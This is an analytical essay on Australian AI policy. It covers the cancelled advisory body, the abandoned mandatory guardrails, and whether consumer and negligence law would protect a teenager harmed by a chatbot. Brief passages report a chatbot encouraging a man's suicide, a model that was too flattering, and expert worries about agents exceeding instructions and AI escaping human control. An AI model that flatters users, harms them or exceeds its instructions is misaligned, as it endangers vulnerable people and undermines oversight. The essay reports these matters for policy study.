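The government first disclosed the cancellation in December 2025, in reply to a written estimates question from the Liberal senator Jane Hume. The department answered that "appointments to the AI advisory body will not proceed" and that it would rely on "existing mechanisms and targeted consultations", together with the new institute. The trade publication InnovationAus reported the answer, and Startup Daily followed on 11 December. The National AI Plan, which the government had published the week before, did not mention the body.

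The documents released in February 2026 added the date of the decision, the cost and the emails. Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms* says that the minister tabled them in the week before Walsh's speech. Burgess treated the cancellation itself as new, but anyone who had followed the Senate's questions knew of it before Walsh spoke.

### The government's reasons

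A spokesperson for Ayres told ABC News that "a more dynamic and responsive approach" had superseded the proposal. (Startup Daily quoted the line in December with "responsible" instead of "responsive".) The spokesperson added that ministers and the department were continually talking to a wide range of experts.

The August talking points gave a vaguer reason. If asked, officials were to say that the government had considered the appointments "in light of the rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and thought it "prudent" to reconsider how it obtained expert advice. The talking points cited the economic reform roundtables and submissions to Productivity Commission inquiries as examples of how it was already doing so. If a nominee pressed them on why the decision had taken 15 months, officials were to describe the search as "rigorous and comprehensive", and could add that what the department had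 learned from it would help shape future consultations.

The government did not announce the institute until late in the year, in November according to AAP and in December according to Evans. Ayres's office may already have been planning it in August, but the alternatives cited in the talking points were consultations, which let people give their views but give no one a continuing role. "Superseded" therefore fits the situation in December better than the decision in August.

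Rapid change is also hardly a reason to have no panel. A fixed panel can fall out of date, but the government can replace members often or add specialists when a new subject comes up. A minister who consults case by case can choose a specialist for each question, but finding and vetting people takes time, as this search had shown. A government with a panel already in place can get an answer within days.

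Charlton gave a different justification in a 2025 speech that Evans quotes. He said the government did not want to "create a single agency responsible for AI" and preferred to make every existing agency responsible for AI in its own field. This is a serious argument against a single AI regulator, but it has little bearing on an advisory panel, which would not have taken responsibility from any agency and might have helped agencies with no AI specialists.

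### The opposition's complaint

The opposition attacked the cancellation for nearly the opposite of Walsh's reason. In *Labor silences business and panders to unions on AI* (Hawke, 2025), Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, called it "a kick in the teeth for the Australian business community". He described the body as a forum where business could discuss regulation with government. He complained that Ayres wanted unions at the "top table" instead, and that the National AI Plan would let unions help design the AI systems used at work.

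Hawke's party had previously criticised such bodies. Cyber Daily's *Australian government stands up new expert AI group* (2024) reported that the opposition called the temporary group a "missed opportunity". When Husic opened consultation on the guardrails that September, the NSW Liberal Party dismissed "announcing advisory bodies" as no substitute for action in *Labor continues its go slow approach to AI* (2024).

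David Pocock, an independent senator, thought business already had too much influence. At Senate estimates he accused the government of "basically giving us industry lines" and urged ministers to listen to independent researchers and community groups. Hawke and Pocock could both regret that the panel was never appointed, because it would have included both kinds of member. News reports of the documents do not name the 12 nominees, so it is unclear which of the two would have been happier with its membership.

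### What outsiders could have added

In AAP's *AI on a budget*, Ayres said he had "no apprehensions" about his department's capacity to give him "frank and fearless advice", the traditional standard for Australian public servants. Departmental staff have advantages over a panel because they work on the subject every day and can see confidential material. Those at the institute can also test AI systems, which a committee that meets a few times a year cannot do. Walsh welcomed the institute when the government announced it.

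Public servants still work for the minister after giving unwelcome advice, and they cannot argue publicly for advice the minister rejects. Walsh could take his argument to the National Press Club because his job did not depend on Ayres. A panel can also cover more fields than a small unit is likely to. The temporary group had members who knew about robotics, copyright, Indigenous culture and how people interact with computers. A standing panel can warn ministers about something they have not asked about, whereas in a "targeted consultation" officials choose the question and who answers it.

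Husic had planned to have both outside advisers and capable staff within the department. The same budget that funded the panel gave the department $8.5 million over two years to strengthen its own capacity to lead the government's work on safe AI. Nobody had proposed relying "solely" on outsiders, although the government's reply to Walsh implied otherwise.

Other decisions also suggest that the two can coexist. Ayres told AAP that Australia had modelled the institute's position on those of Britain and Canada, whose institutes also sit inside government departments. Canada has since appointed an outside advisory council. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) reported in October that it has 13 members, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The Australian government does not object to standing committees as such, either. In June the Digital Transformation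 Agency (2026) announced an AI Review Committee to advise agencies on their own riskier uses of AI, but drew its experts from across government.

An outside panel would be independent of the minister, but its members could still have conflicts of interest. Any industry members would work for companies that gain or lose from the rules they discuss. Academics have interests too. Walsh's grievance over his own books gives him a personal stake in any advice on copyright. According to UNSW, he also called at the Press Club for Australia to double its research spending as a share of the economy, which would probably benefit his own field. These interests don't make him wrong, and a panel can manage such interests, though not remove them, by declaring them and by including people who disagree.

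Ministers can also ignore a panel, as Walsh says they did with nearly all of his advice. But the department consulted his group on the guardrails before proposing them, so for a time the group's work influenced policy. The government changed course after Husic had gone and the Productivity Commission, which is also independent of ministers, urged it to pause the guardrails. Ministers were therefore choosing between two sources of outside advice. A permanent panel might have defended the guardrails against the commission's economists, but it could not have made Ayres keep them.

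No one can check how much of Walsh's advice the government ignored, because he gave it in private. He presented the privacy as an advantage of the group, and it probably did help members speak freely, but it also let ministers reject advice without the public knowing. A permanent panel that advised in private would have had the same weakness. If it had published its advice, ministers could still have rejected it, but senators could have asked them why.

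## The ten mandatory guardrails and why they were dropped

Walsh gave his advice in private, but one part of it is on the record. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which proposed the mandatory guardrails, says the temporary expert group agreed that AI differs from other software in ways that "warrant a specific regulatory response". *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), published by ADM+S, a research centre with three members in the group, credits the group with leading the proposal's development. The government later chose to rely on existing law, so it turned down the advice on this point at least.

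In the paper, officials called Australia's regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. They argued that many existing laws bind the business that uses an AI system, not the company that built it, and that regulators mostly act after someone has been harmed. The guardrails would have required companies to take precautions before harm occurred, as medicine makers already must.

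### What the guardrails required

The duties would have fallen on organisations that develop or deploy AI. Developers design, build, train or adapt AI models, while deployers supply or use AI systems to provide a product or service. One company can be both. Ordinary users would have had no new duties.

| Guardrail | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible and how the company will comply | Do the same, naming who oversees the system in use |
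| 2. Risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks, including those inherent in a general-purpose model | Follow the developer's instructions and manage the risks of its own use |
| 3. Data and security | Check training data, record where it came from and store it securely | Check and protect any data it adds |
| 4. Testing | Test before release and keep monitoring; probe general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities | Watch for new risks |
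| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it and step in | Train the people who oversee it |
| 6. Informing users | Build in ways to label AI-generated content | Tell people when they are dealing with AI or when it helps decide something about them |
| 7. Complaints | None | Let people who are adversely affected complain or challenge an outcome |
| 8. Sharing information | Explain the model's abilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report adverse incidents to the developer |
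| 9. Records | Document design, data and testing | Document deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance before release | Reassess after retraining or a major change |

Most of these duties concern how a company works rather than what its product may do, so their effect would have depended heavily on who checked compliance. The department left open whether developers could do the conformity assessment themselves or would need an outside body or regulator. It also wanted anyone training a very large model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose this to the government.

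### What counted as high-risk

For AI with a known or foreseeable use, the department proposed six principles for deciding whether it was high-risk. Under the first five, an organisation would consider the risk to people's human rights, to their physical or mental health or safety, to their legal position, to groups such as First Nations people, and to the economy, society and environment. Under the sixth, it would consider the severity and extent of these effects. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would count as high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms probably would not.

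General-purpose models were harder to classify because nobody can foresee all their uses. The department proposed in one passage to apply the guardrails to all of them, but said in another that the category "relates only to advanced, highly-capable" models. It also asked the public whether to set a threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 "FLOPS". The glossary defines FLOPS as operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, but those thresholds make sense only as the total number of operations used to train a model.

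### Three ways to make them law

The department put forward three legislative options:

- **Amend existing laws one by one.** Businesses and regulators already know these laws. But regulators might define high-risk AI differently or give it low priority, and many have no power over developers.
- **Pass framework legislation.** One law would define the guardrails, but they would have no force until parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Definitions would be consistent, while each regulator would keep its existing powers and penalties.
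- **Pass a dedicated AI Act.** The guardrails would bind developers and deployers directly, and an independent AI regulator would enforce them. The main risk is duplication, which the department hoped to limit by exempting sectors where existing law was already as strict.

The department did not choose an option, but in its analysis it leaned towards a dedicated Act because it thought careful drafting could deal with most of the drawbacks.

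### A 15-year-old's confidant

Suppose a 15-year-old in Brisbane starts using ChatGPT for homework and later confides in it. OpenAI would be both the developer, because it trains the model, and the deployer, because it supplies the app. If the guardrails applied to all general-purpose models, they would apply here, whatever the teenager used the chatbot for.

With a computing threshold, a companion app built on a smaller model might escape the guardrails. The company would then have to consider whether the app's use made it high-risk. Mental health is one of the six principles, and the department knew of the danger, citing a Belgian man who reportedly ended his life in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him to. But the company would also weigh how likely the harm was and how well its safeguards worked, and might decide that its product was not high-risk. The high-risk uses that the department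 listed from European and Canadian law do not include companionship. The nearest entry, on systems that influence emotions, concerns biometrics.

If the guardrails did apply, those on risk management and testing would probably have mattered most. OpenAI would have had to treat distressed teenagers as foreseeable users, test how the model answered them, and keep monitoring it after release. An Australian regulator could have used the record-keeping duty to ask for the test results without waiting for a lawsuit like the Raine family's. But the records would have been technical documents, and the department did not list users' conversations among them.

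The human oversight requirement was much less clear. The department accepted that a person cannot always supervise AI in real time, and said that in those cases developers should let someone review its outputs and reverse its decisions. That approach suits a decision such as refusing a loan better than it suits a conversation. The department did not say whether staff would have to read messages that software had flagged for self-harm, or how this would fit with a teenager's privacy.

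Other duties would have changed little. The teenager already knows that ChatGPT is a machine, so being told this would have made little difference, and a suicidal child is unlikely to use a complaints process. Deployers would have had to report adverse incidents to developers, but OpenAI is both the deployer and the developer of ChatGPT. The department proposed no general duty to tell the government about a death, and no age checks, parental controls or rules on how a chatbot should respond to talk of suicide.

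A dedicated Act would have given one regulator responsibility for the chatbot. If parliament had only amended existing laws, the chatbot might have had no regulator, because a chatbot used as a confidant is neither a medical device nor a search engine. The department had also not yet proposed any penalties. The guardrails would probably have given this teenager a better-tested chatbot, but they would not have guaranteed a safe answer.

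### How the government changed course

*Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024 and that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October. TechRepublic's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* quotes Husic as promising to act "as soon as we can".

In November a Senate committee on AI backed him. The first of the 13 items in Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* (2024) calls for a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk AI. In Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the committee said that amending existing laws alone would worsen the gaps between them, and that the benefits of a single Act outweighed the risk of duplication. It also wanted the law to name general-purpose models as high-risk, which would have settled the case of the 15-year-old.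 One of its reasons was that Amazon, Meta and Google had avoided its questions. Their avoidance is a good reason to require disclosure, but it is little evidence of how dangerous a particular model is.

The committee could only make recommendations. In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission to hold another inquiry, into how data and digital technology could raise productivity. This inquiry, which helped to end the guardrails, began while Husic was still industry minister, before Ayres took over. Its terms favoured reforms that would raise productivity over those that would best prevent harm.

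The Commission published its interim report on 5 August 2025, according to the law firm HWL Ebsworth. The Commission advised the government to pause all work on the guardrails and first look for gaps in existing law, according to a summary by another law firm, Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). Two days after the report was published, Ayres's adviser sent the email about the cancelled AI Advisory Body. The timing suggests a link, but no published document shows that one led to the other.

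The government released the National AI Plan on 2 December without the guardrails. Women's Agenda's *Ban social media but drop 'mandatory guardrails' on AI?* pointed out that ministers were about to ban under-16s from social media, yet the plan said little about teenagers who use chatbots for comfort and company. The Commission's final report came out on 19 December, as Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies* notes, so only the interim advice could have influenced the plan.

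In its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the Productivity Commission accepted AI-specific law only as "a last resort". The government would first have to show that it could not adapt existing rules well enough, and that technology-neutral law was impractical or inadequate. The Commission cited the guardrails as an example of what to avoid. But it also wanted agencies to urgently finish looking for gaps in existing law, publish the results and act on them.

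The government responded to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee reported and five weeks after Walsh's speech. It grouped the recommendations by theme and never said outright whether it accepted or rejected a dedicated Act, but wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks (Australian Government, 2026). Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, complains that the government abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation" and never acknowledged that it had previously found existing law inadequate. The complaint is fair. Ministers may have had good reasons to change their minds, but the Commission, not the government, published the fullest argument for doing so.

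### The $116 billion estimate

The Commission estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to Australia's gross domestic product (GDP) over the next decade. It began with published studies predicting that AI would raise multifactor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) by between 0.5 and 13 per cent in ten years. After examining the studies' assumptions, the Commission judged a gain above 2.3 per cent likely.

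It then converted this into a gain of about 4.3 per cent in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. The second figure is larger because businesses usually invest more when their equipment becomes more productive, which raises output per hour further. Holding population, employment and working hours at current levels, the Commission applied the 4.3 per cent to GDP:

0.043 × $2.7 trillion ≈ $116 billion

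The $2.7 trillion is roughly Australia's GDP for one year, so the result seems to be the increase in annual output by the end of the decade, not a ten-year total. The Commission called the result a "back of the envelope" estimate. At the bottom of the published range, 0.5 per cent, the gain falls to about $26 billion.

The $116 billion estimate compares an economy that gains from AI with one that does not, rather than Australia with and without guardrails, so it is not what the guardrails would have cost. If they had slowed adoption enough to lose a tenth of the gain, the cost would have been about $11.6 billion a year. If they had instead made people trust AI more and raised the gain by a tenth, the benefit would have been the same size. The estimate gives no reason to prefer either assumption. It also holds employment constant, which leaves out any losses from people being out of work,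 and GDP does not measure harms such as a teenager's distress.

In its 2024 paper, the department quoted a similar figure, $45 billion to $115 billion from generative AI alone, from a report by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia. It used the figure to argue for effective regulation, saying that low public trust was slowing adoption. So a large benefit from AI is compatible with both policies.

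### The case for dropping the guardrails

The Productivity Commission's main evidence on cost came from the General Data Protection Regulation, Europe's privacy law. One survey found that companies with at least 5,000 employees spent more than US$3 million on average to comply. Other studies found that technology venture investment fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States, and that the number of new apps entering the market halved. The Commission acknowledged that most of this evidence is short-term and that the effects may have faded as companies adapted.

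Europe's privacy law is also an imperfect comparison, because it applies to almost every business that handles personal data, while the guardrails were meant for high-risk AI. Still, the guardrails would have required documents and assessments, and the department itself warned that record-keeping could be a major burden for small businesses. The Senate committee answered this objection only for the largest companies, arguing that any firm able to build a general-purpose model could afford to comply.

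Businesses also told the Commission that uncertainty was holding back investment, but uncertainty about regulation is a different problem from regulation itself. The software company MYOB wanted to know what was happening to the guardrails and whom they would cover, and the health company Montu said that a lack of clear rules "creates risks of its own". Dropping the proposal gave businesses certainty only while the government kept to that decision, and by November 2026 the government was proposing binding obligations for makers of frontier AI.

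The Commission argued that few of AI's risks are wholly new and that existing law covers many of them. It makes sense to look for gaps in the law first, because rules written before the gaps are known may make companies comply twice for little extra protection. Supporters of the guardrails replied that looking takes time, during which people go unprotected. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025) warned that delay could expose people to significant harm, and the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025) urged the government to regulate proactively. Their reply is stronger if the gaps are large. Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, agreed with the department that existing law was not fit for purpose, but the Treasury concluded in October 2025 that consumer law, at least, was broadly adequate.

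Vague scope was the proposal's worst fault. Even the Reserve Bank of Australia, in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, asked for clarity about what the terms covered. Read literally, the proposal applied to a café that writes its menus with ChatGPT, because the café is deploying a system built on a general-purpose model. The department plainly didn't intend this, since it wanted low-risk uses to develop "largely unimpeded", but it had not yet written an exemption. The committee proposed combining general principles with a list of examples, which both the Law Council and the Tech Council supported. Better drafting could have fixed much of the problem, so the vagueness was a stronger reason to revise the guardrails than to abandon them.

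Australia is also a small market, and foreign companies build most of the leading models. If Australian rules were unusually demanding, a company might release its products there late or not at all. The department planned to avoid this by following the European Union and Canada, so that companies could meet similar rules in all three places. That plan weakened in January 2025, when Canada's AI bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary session. Europe's law remained, and companies that had done the testing and paperwork for Europe could have reused much of it in Australia.

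The case for delaying the guardrails was therefore stronger than the case for dropping them. The department had not settled their scope, the penalties or what kind of law to use, so parliament could not sensibly have passed them as they stood. But a consultation paper is supposed to leave such questions open, and ministers could have answered them for the riskiest products first.

### Would regulation win votes?

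Walsh has also suggested that regulating AI would win votes. A survey taken a month before his speech supports his view of public opinion, but is less clear evidence about votes. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation that calls for clear and enforceable AI rules, commissioned the survey of 2,010 adults, which ran from 20 to 28 January 2026. It used quotas for age, gender and region, and the results were weighted to match the population. Calabrese, in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, reports that almost two-thirds thought AI was moving too fast, and that most thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

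Support for strict regulation depended heavily on the choices offered. Respondents most often preferred a balanced approach that would keep people safe while allowing innovation. When the pollsters offered only minimal or strict rules, 69 per cent chose strict ones. This shows that most Australians would rather have too much regulation than too little, but not that 69 per cent would choose strict rules over a moderate alternative. The question also did not describe the guardrails or mention any cost. Support for the strict option had risen since the foundation's previous survey in August 2025.

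The survey suggests that the public would support AI rules if a government proposed them, but it did not measure how many people would change their vote to get them. AI came eighth in importance among ten technology issues, well behind privacy and the future of employment, though worries about AI may be part of both. Only 9 per cent of respondents had heard of the National AI Plan or the AI Safety Institute. With so few voters aware of the plan, ministers probably risked little by dropping the guardrails.

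## How the National AI Plan relies on existing law

The plan that replaced the guardrails is largely about economic growth. According to a summary by APO, an Australian library of policy research, its three goals are to capture the opportunity of AI through infrastructure, local capability and investment, to spread the benefits through adoption, training and better public services, and to keep Australians safe. The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) lists nine actions to meet these goals. The government's answer to Walsh is mostly in Action 7, "Mitigate harms", which takes up about four pages from page 28. Actions 8 and 9 cover voluntary good practice and international cooperation.

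### What Action 7 commits the government to do

Action 7 relies on technology-neutral law, which applies to conduct whatever tool someone uses. Each agency and regulator remains responsible for AI harms in its own field, and the new institute advises them. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, the chapter of the plan that contains Action 7, lists eight areas of work:

| Area | What the government undertakes | Who is responsible |
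|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Build expertise in Australia and with other countries | Nobody named |
| Consumer law | Consult the states on minor clarifications and make them "when appropriate" | Treasury reviewed the law |
| Online harms | Use industry codes and criminal law on deepfakes; consider restrictions on "nudify" apps and reforms on algorithmic bias | Nobody named |
| Copyright | Consult on possible changes, without a text and data mining exception | Attorney-General's Department |
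| Healthcare | Assess how AI affects health regulation | Department of Health, Disability and Ageing |
| Medical software | Oversee AI in medical devices | Therapeutic Goods Administration |
| Security | Continue work on the most serious risks | Home Affairs, intelligence agencies and police |
| Privacy | Develop a modernised Privacy Act | Attorney-General |

None of the eight has a deadline, and nearly all describe work that had begun before the plan. The government was only "considering" preventative measures against child abuse material and breaches of Indigenous data sovereignty, and had yet to consider how its crisis framework would handle AI harms. It wrote that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary, but set no test for when that would be. The chapter doesn't mention chatbots or the digital duty of care, which the government had promised in November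 2024 and which would legally require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users.

The phrase "a single dot point" comes from the headline of the article by Bello y Villarino and Fraser. It is unfair as a description of Action 7, which runs to several pages and has eight dot points in its main list alone. It is closer to the truth about the plan's legal effect, since lawyers at Bird & Bird, quoted in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, noted that the plan created no new legal obligations. A fairer complaint would be that Action 7 contains very few new decisions.

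### A family's claim under consumer law

Suppose the 15-year-old in Brisbane, after months of confiding in ChatGPT, self-harms and spends a week in hospital. The parents read the chat history and find answers that encouraged it. Parliament did not write Australia's compensation laws with chatbots in mind, so the family's lawyers would have to fit the case into older categories. (Online safety codes do cover some chatbots, but the eSafety Commissioner enforces them, not families.)

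The most direct claim is under the Australian Consumer Law, which applies in every state. It makes a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a safety defect in its goods, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The family would have to prove that ChatGPT counts as goods, that it had a safety defect, and that the defect caused the injury.

It is uncertain whether ChatGPT counts as goods. Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) explains that the legal definition includes computer software. In 2016, in a case against the American games company Valve, the Federal Court confirmed that this covers software supplied over the internet, although some of the data that comes with it may fall outside the definition. A teenager who uses ChatGPT downloads at most a small app, while the model runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company could argue that it supplies a service.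 The families suing in California face the same dispute. If OpenAI won that argument, the Brisbane family would lose the defect claim and have to show instead that the company had failed to provide its service with due care and skill, or that the service was unfit for its purpose.

A product has a safety defect if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. A court considers the marketing, the warnings, and what people might reasonably be expected to do with the product. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it didn't expect a distressed teenager to confide in ChatGPT, because it had written rules for such conversations.

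The hospital stay helps the family's claim because the law clearly covers physical injury. Mental harm counts as "personal injury" under the Competition and Consumer Act, which contains the consumer law, only if it is a recognised psychiatric illness. Treasury cites an academic argument that courts might go further, but no court has yet applied the defect provisions to psychological harm. A teenager with diagnosed depression would therefore have a better claim than one who had become isolated and dependent on the chatbot. The parents could also claim for their own losses from their child's injury.

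OpenAI would have two main defences. It could argue that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. That defence suits a product like a kettle better than software that the company keeps changing, so Treasury thought it might need amending. OpenAI could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That is hard to establish, because a company cannot rely on its own ignorance, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged in April 2025 that one of its models was too flattering.

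The family might also say that OpenAI misled them about how safe ChatGPT was. A company can break the rule against misleading conduct even if it acts honestly and reasonably, and sometimes by staying silent about something customers would expect it to disclose. However, the Act generally bars damages for death or personal injury caused by misleading conduct. The rule is more useful to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, which can seek penalties. In 2022 it won penalties against the hotel comparison site Trivago, whose algorithm had produced misleading results.

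### Negligence and privacy law

A negligence claim, which rests mostly on judge-made law, does not depend on whether a chatbot is a good or a service. The family would have to show that OpenAI owed the teenager a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable risk, and that this failure caused the injury. They could sue any company whose carelessness contributed to the injury, and a court could award damages for medical costs, lost earnings and suffering. If there is no physical injury, courts generally require a recognised psychiatric illness here too.

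According to Bello y Villarino and Fraser, Australian courts have heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence or consumer law. So nobody knows what precautions a judge would expect of a chatbot company. OpenAI's published safety tests might help the family because they are evidence of how much a developer can reduce harmful answers when it tries.

The Privacy Act regulates how organisations collect, use, disclose and protect personal information. Under it, the family would have to show that OpenAI had mishandled what the teenager told it, for example by disclosing the chats. They could then complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order compensation. Since June 2025 people have also been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy that was intentional or reckless. These remedies don't help when a company gives dangerous answers in a conversation but keeps it confidential. The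 Act would probably be most useful for gathering evidence, because people can ask a company for the personal information it holds about them, including old conversations.

Planned changes to privacy law may not help much either. From 10 December 2026, organisations must describe automated decision-making in their privacy policies (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026, *AI Transparency in Practice*). A chatbot's reply to a teenager is probably not the kind of decision this rule covers. Fraser reported that in July 2026, seven months after the government put privacy reform in the plan, ministers listed consultation on a second round of privacy reforms among their AI safety priorities.

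### Where proof would break down

The parents have the chat history, so they could prove what ChatGPT told their child, but it would be much harder to prove why it gave those answers. Even developers cannot fully explain a model's output, and the company holds the evidence about training and testing, which it may regard as a trade secret. Treasury points out that a customer seeking a refund only has to show that a product malfunctioned, not why. But a refund is of little use to this family, and to get damages they must prove that the malfunction caused the harm.

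That would be difficult even if everyone understood the model perfectly. OpenAI would probably argue, as it has in the Raine case, that the teenager's distress began before they used the chatbot. The family would need psychiatric evidence about what would have happened without the chatbot, which access to the model could not provide. Bello y Villarino and Fraser rightly emphasise that the complexity of AI makes it hard to assign responsibility, but the complexity of the teenager's life may be the bigger obstacle in a case like this.

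The European Union considered a partial remedy in its proposed AI Liability Directive. Courts would sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system to fail, leaving the company to disprove it. The EU never adopted the proposal, and Treasury found too little evidence to justify copying it. The presumption would have helped the Brisbane family link OpenAI's carelessness to ChatGPT's answers, but not those answers to the injury.

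If the teenager had instead used a companion app built on another company's model, the two companies could blame each other. Consumer law reduces this problem by letting customers bring many claims against the business that supplied the product, which can then recover the cost from a manufacturer at fault. It also treats an importer as the manufacturer if the actual manufacturer has no place of business in Australia. But an app that a teenager downloads directly from an overseas company may have no importer.

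Australian law can reach foreign companies, as the ACCC's case against Valve showed. Since 2022, claimants in the Federal Court have been able to serve papers abroad without its permission, and the ACCC can demand information from companies outside Australia. But the ACCC is a public agency with its own lawyers, while a family would have to pay for technical and psychiatric experts and might then have to collect any award from a company whose assets are mostly overseas. An article in Startup Daily objects to the plan on similar grounds and calls for accountability that does not depend on individuals defeating well-resourced corporations in court.

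### Whether existing protections are adequate

Treasury concluded in October 2025 that consumer law is "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI. It had taken submissions for four weeks in late 2024 and held two roundtables, and most participants supported the current law. Treasury mainly argued that broad principles can cover products nobody had thought of when parliament wrote the law, while detailed rules soon go out of date. It also found that Australians had protections similar to those in the EU, Britain and Singapore, and in some cases better. It suggested clarifying the definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer", but saw no reason to give the ACCC new powers because of AI.

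In the plan, the government described these suggestions as "minor opportunities to clarify existing rules", but Treasury had called the uncertainty about goods and services "a barrier" to applying the law to new technologies. How that uncertainty is resolved could determine whether the Brisbane family has a defect claim.

Treasury's conclusion also depended on other laws, some of which did not exist yet. Treasury found consumer law adequate "in combination with other relevant legal frameworks" and pointed to the promised digital duty of care and a planned ban on unfair trading practices. It also thought regulatory guidance would be most useful after the government finished its reforms on high-risk AI, which then still included the mandatory guardrails. Two months later the government dropped the guardrails and cited Treasury's review as evidence that consumers already had strong protections.

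Consumers who have a right under consumer law also don't always get a remedy. Treasury cites a 2023 survey in which only 69 per cent of consumers who had tried to fix a recent problem with a purchase had resolved it. A third of those who had resolved it were unhappy with the result, so at most 46 per cent of the whole group were satisfied. The survey covered purchases of all kinds, and a claim about a chatbot would usually be harder.

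Existing law gives ministers some powers they could use without parliament's approval. The responsible minister can order a recall of goods that may cause injury, or set a mandatory safety standard that prescribes tests and warnings. No recall has been based on psychological risk, and in 2025 Treasury found no evidence to justify a safety standard for AI. Both powers cover only goods and a narrow category of services, such as installation and repair, so a chatbot would have to be treated as goods.

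Bello y Villarino and Fraser think existing law is less ready than this. The lack of test cases supports them, although a new AI Act would begin with none either. But parliament could use a new Act to settle basic questions, such as whether a chatbot counts as goods, without waiting for someone to sue. The scholars also count at least 21 mandatory or quasi-mandatory state and federal policies on AI in government. This is good evidence of fragmentation, but these policies cover how public servants use AI, not what companies may sell to teenagers. The scholars add that regulators will need more money and better coordination to enforce privacy, consumer and discrimination law against AI companies. That is plausible, but they give no figures for the regulators' budgets or workloads.

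In August 2025, Treasurer Chalmers said the government would do a "gap analysis" to see whether existing legislation was enough or whether Australia needed "one overarching bill", according to AAP's *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*. Four months later, the government chose in the plan to rely on existing law, while writing that it "continues to assess" whether that law is suitable.

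A charity had meanwhile published an analysis of its own. Good Ancestors, which campaigns for an Australian AI Act, surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. According to Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), they considered five threats:

- AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that make errors or invent results
- agents that exceed their instructions
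- misuse of models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards
- models that help people make weapons or conduct cyberattacks
- AI systems that escape human control

The experts judged whether current measures were adequate, how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe that harm might be. The threshold for "moderate" harm was ten deaths, 19 casualties or more than $20 million in economic cost. Large majorities found current measures inadequate for all five threats, including over 93 per cent for loss of control and 86 per cent for misuse of downloadable models. They considered loss of control the most dangerous threat but not the most likely.

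The survey should be read with caution because its sponsor, Good Ancestors, wanted an AI Act, chose the threats, and released the results during the government's economic roundtable. People who specialise in the risks of AI are also likely to worry about them more than other experts do. None of the threats resembles a chatbot harming a distressed child, so the survey is little help in judging whether consumer law or negligence law would protect that child. It is more useful as evidence about frontier AI, where the experts doubted that any existing regulator was in charge. Even the press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), accepted that Ayres's approach could address some risks if the government resourced and coordinated it properly.

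### How agencies follow the government's own AI policy

The government's own use of AI provides a small test of how a rule works without a penalty. Since February 2025, most federal agencies have had to publish a statement explaining how they use AI and protect the public. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and another colleague searched for these statements six months after the deadline. They eventually collected 110, some of them voluntary, but found none for 30 bodies that the policy might cover.

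The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, had a list of 92 bodies and believed all of them had complied. One was a health agency that had stopped operating in 2014.

Many statements gave the public little information. In five cases, Weatherall and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agency used AI at all. The eSafety Commissioner's office, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI" for several purposes. Another 19 statements repeated or paraphrased the policy's wording that the public does not interact with AI, or feel significant effects from it, without human review. This wording leaves unclear whether the agency keeps AI away from the public or uses it on the public with human review. The researchers blamed the official standard for combining separate questions in one sentence. Some agencies were much clearer. IP Australia, for example, described an automated tool that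 checks trade marks.

Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, counted differently and found 101 statements and 72 eligible bodies without one. The typical statement was only about 500 words but required university-level reading skills. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and that for 74 per cent of them, public information did not show whether they did so.

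Agencies face no consequences for ignoring the transparency policy, and courts are traditionally reluctant to grant a remedy when an agency breaches a policy rather than a law. The Digital Transformation Agency has since fixed one of the problems by linking to the statements from one page, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*. Still, the results cast doubt on the voluntary guidance that Action 8 offers businesses. They are weaker evidence against Action 7, because consumer and privacy law carry penalties.

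### The dilemma of control

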